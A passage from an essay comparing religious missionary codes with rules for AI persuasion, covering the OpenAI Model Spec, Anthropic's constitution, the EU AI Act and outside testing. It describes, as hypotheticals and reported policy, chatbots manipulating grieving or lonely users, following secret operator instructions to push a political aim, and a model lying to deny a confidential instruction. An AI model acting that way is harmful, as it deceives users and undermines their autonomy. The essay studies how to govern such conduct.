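Advertising rules deal well with hidden sponsors. They could require the companion to disclose that a party had paid for its opinions, but they would have little to offer if nobody had paid. Burtell and Woodside identify another gap. American regulators don't evaluate "puffery", such as a claim to be the best product ever, presumably because customers recognise it as sales talk. The man might take the same words seriously from a trusted companion. Advertising also receives less constitutional protection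 in America than political or religious speech, so a rule that is lawful for product advertising may not be lawful for religious persuasion.

Product liability, which Stanger and Schneier favour, puts responsibility on the company and stops it from blaming the machine. Judge Conway let Garcia's claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed on this basis. But Dobson Santiago observes that a chatbot's design is hard to separate from its words. A manipulative companion chatbot's defect is in what it tells the user, unlike a lawnmower's missing blade guard. The lonely man would also need to show an injury, and a changed vote probably wouldn't count as one.

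Heesen proposes treating AI companions as a type of media, with critical attention to how they verify, frame and filter information. This approach addresses the selective use of facts and fits McKenna's worry about a few powerful suppliers. It is less suited to a user's friendship with a companion, because a newspaper doesn't address each reader by name or reply to objections at any hour.

The religious codes address the companion's conduct more directly, since they forbid psychological pressure and require respect for a person's answer. They also allow for the possibility that the two sides will never agree about the message. But they offer the man no compensation and don't make a company examine what its product does to millions of people. Product liability and media rules are more useful for those purposes.

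### Whose codes are they?

Most of these codes are Christian, and some may protect established faiths against newcomers, so a secular user might reasonably ask why churches should have any say in how a chatbot argues about taxes. But the rules can be defended without their theology. Secular researchers also condemn threats and deception, and the participants from six religions at Lariano agreed that nobody should exploit children or attach ulterior motives to aid.

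McKenna raises a difficulty for any set of rules. If AI may persuade people only of true things, with good intentions and a fair balance of arguments, opponents of its message will dispute whether it has met those conditions. Someone who distrusts a new vaccine will distrust a chatbot that promotes it, however careful the health officials are. Rules about conduct avoid much of this trouble. People who disagree about the vaccine can still agree on whether the chatbot disclosed its aim and stopped when asked, though they will find it harder to agree on whether it described the other side fairly.

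The Christian origin of the codes matters most on the question of scale, where AI differs most from a missionary. The main codes concentrate on how individuals treat each other and largely leave out a fear raised by Wande Abimbola and Swami Dayananda Saraswati about the combined effect of many conversions. A code for an AI that talks to millions of people would have to address that effect.

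## Who should write and enforce rules for AI persuasion?

Churches wrote the missionary codes to govern their own conduct, and AI developers are now writing rules for themselves too. Richards and colleagues make the fullest case for self-regulation. After comparing nineteen missionary codes, they concluded that voluntary rules are more likely than state regulation to prevent or settle conflicts over conversion.

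### The case for voluntary codes

They first argue that governments regulate proselytism badly because officials know little about why and how people seek converts, have no basis for judging religious questions, and tend to act only after trouble has started. Officials also have little influence over a missionary who feels bound by conscience to preach. The Pew Forum nevertheless counted 75 countries whose laws directly or indirectly prohibit religious persuasion.

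Such laws mainly burden minorities, and Richards and colleagues think this can make violence worse. They draw on the sociologists Brian Grim and Roger Finke, who argue that public hostility leads a government to restrict a minority, and the restriction then encourages more hostility. India's anti-conversion laws, under which hostile neighbours can start a police case, fit this account fairly well.

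Voluntary codes are cheaper and quicker to change. They can also include commitments that a neutral state could not demand, such as acknowledging what is good in another religion. Richards and colleagues value "buy-in" most, because people follow rules more willingly when they have helped to write them. Missions that depend on donations also have a reputation to protect, and a mission that breaks a code it signed looks hypocritical.

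Some of this applies to AI companies, which understand their models better than legislators do and can change their rules within weeks. But the argument from reputation is weaker, because users rarely find out that a chatbot steered them, whereas a donor may hear about a missionary who bribed a village. Buy-in also works differently. A company needs it from its managers rather than its chatbot, and those managers must accept lower revenue when a rule makes users leave sooner.

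### Codes written together and codes written alone

Richards and colleagues found that codes written by several faiths, or by non-governmental organisations, were better suited to resolving conflict than codes written within one faith. They relied on three case studies, including the Oslo Coalition's ground rules and the Christian Muslim Forum's guidelines. Musharraf Hussain, a former chair of the Forum, recalled that work on its guidelines began with scepticism and mistrust and ended in cooperation.

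The third is the World Council of Churches' 1997 code. Orthodox clerics helped to draft it after missionaries had arrived in large numbers in Eastern Europe, where Armenian patriarchs accused them of "soul stealing". One of its goals was for churches to avoid all competition in mission. Richards and colleagues compare this kind of code to the bylaws of a cartel.

Richards and colleagues also found two exceptions, which they count among the helpful codes. Christian minorities in India and Malaysia wrote these codes on their own, but did so to reassure suspicious neighbours. So the number of religions on the committee may matter less than whether the drafters have a reason to care what outsiders think.

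The evidence for this is thin. Richards and colleagues judged how likely each code was to help, but they did not count conflicts before and after a code came into use, or compare places with and without one. Their criteria included respect for several traditions, which favours interfaith codes almost by definition. They also concede that publicity is the codes' only concrete means of enforcement. Their study offers good advice on how to write a code, but it can't show that having one makes missionaries behave better.

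AI developers mostly write their own rules, as a single church might write its own code for evangelism. A joint code would include more points of view, but large developers could also act as a cartel and use it to shut out small ones. Suppose the largest developers agreed that nobody should release a persuasive chatbot without first testing it on 10,000 people. Google could afford that, but a small mosque with its own study assistant could not. A fairer rule would require more testing as a chatbot's audience grows.

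### OpenAI's rulebook

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Under the new version, a model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. It may take a side when asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains "human agency" as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

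The new version comes closest to the religious codes on reflection time and respect for a person's answer. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI tells its model to consider how users might respond to facts they have overlooked or to a chance to think again, for instance before sending an angry email. But the model must not treat its guess about what users would eventually decide as a decision they have made. If a man asks for help writing a letter to resign from his church, the model could ask whether he has considered how his parents will react. If he says he has, it should help him write the letter.

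Who can switch a rule off matters as much as what it requires. An earlier version of the Model Spec, which OpenAI (2025) published in October 2025, gives each rule a level of authority. Operators, whom OpenAI calls "developers", can override some rules but not others:

| Concern in the religious codes | Closest rule in the October 2025 Model Spec | Can an operator switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion and manipulation | Nobody may use the models for targeted or large-scale manipulation | No |
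| Breaking natural ties with family | The model may not form a relationship that undermines the user's human relationships | No |
| Treating other religions fairly | The model must apply the same standards in similar situations | No |
| Truthfulness | The model should not flatter users or change its view just to agree with them | Yes |
| Open aims | The model keeps the operator's instructions private by default | The operator can choose to disclose them |

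Mowshowitz found that the 2026 version left the ban on manipulation unchanged and kept fundamentally the same order of authority. Most rules are still defaults that users and operators can change.

The rule on human relationships is the strongest of these protections. In OpenAI's example, a user is thinking of giving up on friends, and the model is forbidden to suggest relying on the chatbot instead. The rule would also restrain the companion chatbot that makes a lonely man feel he is betraying their friendship if he questions its politics.

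The rule on flattery is weaker because an operator can override it. Some reasons for doing so are harmless, such as a game in which the user plays a king surrounded by courtiers, because the user knows about the flattery and has chosen it. Users haven't made that choice when an operator turns on flattery to keep them subscribed.

### Secret instructions

The October 2025 version conflicts most with the religious codes on being open about one's aims. OpenAI compares an operator's instructions to a training manual that a customer service agent has studied but should not show to customers. By default, a model must not quietly follow instructions when doing so would mislead the user, but this protection does not apply if the operator has marked the instructions as confidential.

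OpenAI even preferred that a model lie rather than reveal a confidential instruction, though only as a last resort, and it expected such cases to be very rare. In its example, a strictly confidential instruction forbids the word "delve." A user who suspects this keeps asking about it, and the model eventually denies having seen the phrase.

A secret instruction about the word "delve" harms nobody. But if a chatbot denied having a secret instruction to promote a party's housing policy, it would be acting like the recruiters who told David Molko that their group had no religious connection. OpenAI's ban on manipulation might forbid such an instruction, but if a chatbot were given one anyway, the user would have no way to find out.

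OpenAI had a sensible reason for some secrecy, since instructions that stop a model from revealing dangerous information may contain that information. But this reason doesn't justify hiding a persuasive aim. An operator could keep the wording of its instructions private and still let the chatbot disclose that its purpose is to win support for a policy.

OpenAI has committed to making its models' important rules visible to users in its own products, such as ChatGPT, and encourages but doesn't require operators to do the same. It generally gives operators broad latitude because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much will lose business. That may work when a chatbot annoys people by refusing reasonable requests, but users can't leave over an instruction they don't know about. OpenAI also says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it aims to make answers benefit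 the user, and not to pursue revenue or time in the app that does the user no good. An operator's chatbot should meet the same standard.

### From written rules to behaviour

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have answers too obvious to show the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. Elmer Thiessen's ethics of evangelism had a similar weakness, because examples such as flirty fishing (using sex to win converts) and a silent Jehovah's Witness are easy to judge. A useful example for the Model Spec would be a bereaved user who asks whether to join the group that has been feeding her.

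OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules, as Constantin reports. In the tests of advice on changing religion, GPT 5.4 favoured some religions over others, as every model did, even though OpenAI had already required its models to apply the same standards in similar situations. Some of the difference may be defensible, but a company can't show that its chatbot is fair just by having a rule that requires fairness.

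### Anthropic and Microsoft

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Religious writers disagree in much the same way. Thiessen wants missionaries to act out of love, while the Christian Muslim Forum mostly tells them what to do and what to avoid.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude allows it to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. The constitution rules out bribery and techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. These limits are unusually close to the religious rules on inducement and manipulation. Operators can adjust much of Claude's behaviour, but they may not direct it to manipulate users against their own interests.

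Good character could help a model in situations that no rule anticipates, but outsiders can't easily test for it. A tester can check whether Claude accepts a user's goodbye much more easily than whether it does so out of respect for the user.

Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

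No rule on persuasion can work without human control, because a developer can't correct a model that resists correction. But human control mostly protects people from a model that disobeys. If a chatbot obeys an operator's order to frighten pensioners into changing their votes, it is under human control, but the pensioners still need protection from the operator.

### Should developers test for persuasion?

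In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the system it uses to test models for severe risks before release. It decided to handle the risk mainly through its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by watching for misuse after release.

Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, told Fortune (2025) that "downgrading deception strikes me as a mistake" when models were becoming more persuasive. He wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. An anonymous safety researcher at another organisation found OpenAI's decision reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

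The researcher is right about the difficulty. Google DeepMind's experiment on manipulation needed more than 10,000 participants, and the frequency of manipulative cues did not reliably predict how far people changed their minds. But the experiment showed that a developer can run such a test. DeepMind had added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, and Akbulut and colleagues explain that it published early results when it released Gemini 3 Pro.

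A more basic problem with relying on terms of service is that they also bind only OpenAI's customers, not OpenAI. They can stop a campaign from using ChatGPT to write deceptive messages, but they don't help if ChatGPT itself pushes millions of people towards one side because of a flaw in its training. Monitoring for misuse is unlikely to find such a flaw, because nobody has misused the product. The Model Spec does address ChatGPT's own conduct, but without testing nobody knows how well the model follows it.

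### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that directly addresses manipulation by AI. Two bans in its Article 5 have applied since February 2025. One covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the other covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be an effect of the system rather than its objective, so a company can't avoid the bans simply by saying it meant well. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

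The European Commission issued guidelines on these bans in February 2025. They aren't binding, but they help distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects a person's autonomy. They count physical, psychological and financial damage as harm.

Suppose a religious community's chatbot tells the widow, in her husband's voice, to give away his life insurance money. Losing $40,000 could well count as significant harm. She may not belong to a protected group, because grief isn't on the list, though a lawyer could argue that it is part of her social situation. The ban on manipulative techniques might cover her either way.

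Suppose the chatbot uses the same voice to persuade her to join the community, and she is happy there. To find a violation, a court would probably have to decide that her new religion had harmed her, which a neutral court should refuse to do. The religious codes condemn the chatbot's conduct in both cases because their rules don't depend on whether the convert ended up worse off.

Testers will also find it difficult to prove before release that a system meets the threshold of being likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause real harm to the people in their experiments, so they measured small changes in belief and behaviour instead. Much of the convincing evidence will therefore come from people who have already been significantly harmed.

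Since August 2026, the Act has also required chatbots to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This lets people end the conversation, but the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggests it will do little to reduce a chatbot's influence on those who continue. Disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions reduced its influence much more in that experiment, but the Act's rule on identifying AI doesn't require this.

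### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The EU also published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025, which developers of general-purpose models can use to show that they are meeting their legal duties. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the code within months of removing persuasion from its own framework, and so agreed to assess a closely related risk in Europe.

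This arrangement avoids some weaknesses of the missionary codes. Experts can revise the details without waiting for new legislation, and a developer that ignores the code must still comply with the law. Richards and colleagues hoped that missionary codes would gain similar influence by helping courts interpret human rights. The World Council of Churches' 1956 report helped the court in this way in the Kokkinakis case, and Judge Pettiti wanted judges to use such texts more.

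The code's main gap is its focus on severe, large-scale risks from the most capable models. A small companion app that makes users feel guilty about leaving could fall outside the code. Akbulut and colleagues also note that the code, like the Act, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

### What outside testers can check

A company that tests its own chatbot has a reason to choose easy questions, which outside testers lack if they don't depend on the company for money or access. Outside testers can already check a good deal by posing as users, including whether a chatbot lets them leave when they say goodbye and whether it treats two religions alike. DarkBench, an existing test, measures sycophancy and tactics that keep users from leaving.

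Automated tests like this are cheap, but they can't show whether anyone changed their mind. Akbulut and colleagues argue that whether manipulation succeeds depends on both the chatbot and the person, so a simulated user is a poor substitute for a real one. They have published their methods and materials, so a university could repeat the experiment with another company's model. An ethics board at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the original experiment, but a repeat by people outside the company would be more convincing.

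Operators' instructions also make testing harder. A tester might find that a developer's model is fair, while a political party using the same model has secretly instructed it to favour the party's candidate. The tester therefore has to examine the finished product as well, and could still miss the bias if the instructions apply only to certain users, such as undecided voters in one city.

Testers can't solve this problem alone, because no operator has to show them its instructions. A law could give an accredited tester the right to see those instructions in confidence, along with records of when they changed. It could also require large developers to publish how their chatbots' answers lean across thousands of conversations on disputed subjects, since no single user can see the pattern. These powers would be easier to defend than a broad ban on undue influence, because an official can demand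 instructions without having to decide which beliefs are naive.

Governments would still need oversight, because one that dislikes a minority religion could inspect that religion's chatbot every month and leave the majority's alone. Publishing a list of whom the testers inspected, and why, would make such bias harder to hide and help show whether large companies receive gentler treatment than small ones.

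### Who speaks for the people being persuaded?

Missionaries wrote most of the missionary codes. The Oslo Coalition did better than most by including Muslims and humanists, whose communities missionaries might approach. But community leaders don't always speak for converts. For example, a bishop and an imam could easily agree to stop competing for members, which would leave a young woman who wanted to hear from both worse off.

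AI developers have begun to ask their users what the rules should be. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in early 2025 partly in response to outside comments (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). It also ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that the participants weren't yet representative of the wider public but had already influenced some changes. When OpenAI published the 2026 version, it again asked the public where they disagreed.

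An open invitation to comment on the rules will mostly attract people who already follow AI closely and organised groups with interests to protect. A teenager who talks to an AI companion every night is unlikely to write to its developer about the rules. Even a representative sample of 1,000 people might include only one or two Jehovah's Witnesses, though models treat that religion worse than almost any other.

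A randomly chosen panel would be better if it also included people who have experienced particular kinds of pressure, such as former members of high-pressure groups, people who have recently lost a partner, and members of small religions. The panel could have the right to publish its objections and receive a public answer from the developer. It wouldn't need a veto, which could let any group block criticism of itself.

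People also need somewhere to take a complaint. A procedure modeled on the Oslo Coalition's could let a user complain first to the operator, then to the developer, then to an independent mediator. With the user's permission, the mediator could read the conversation and the operator's instructions, which would settle many disputes about what the chatbot said and why.

Complaints will never be enough, though, because people whom a chatbot has manipulated may not know it, and so would have no reason to contact a mediator. In the trial against champion debaters, listeners could barely tell when a persuader was making inaccurate claims. The panel would therefore need to see what outside testers had found, and be able to ask them to investigate when nobody had complained.
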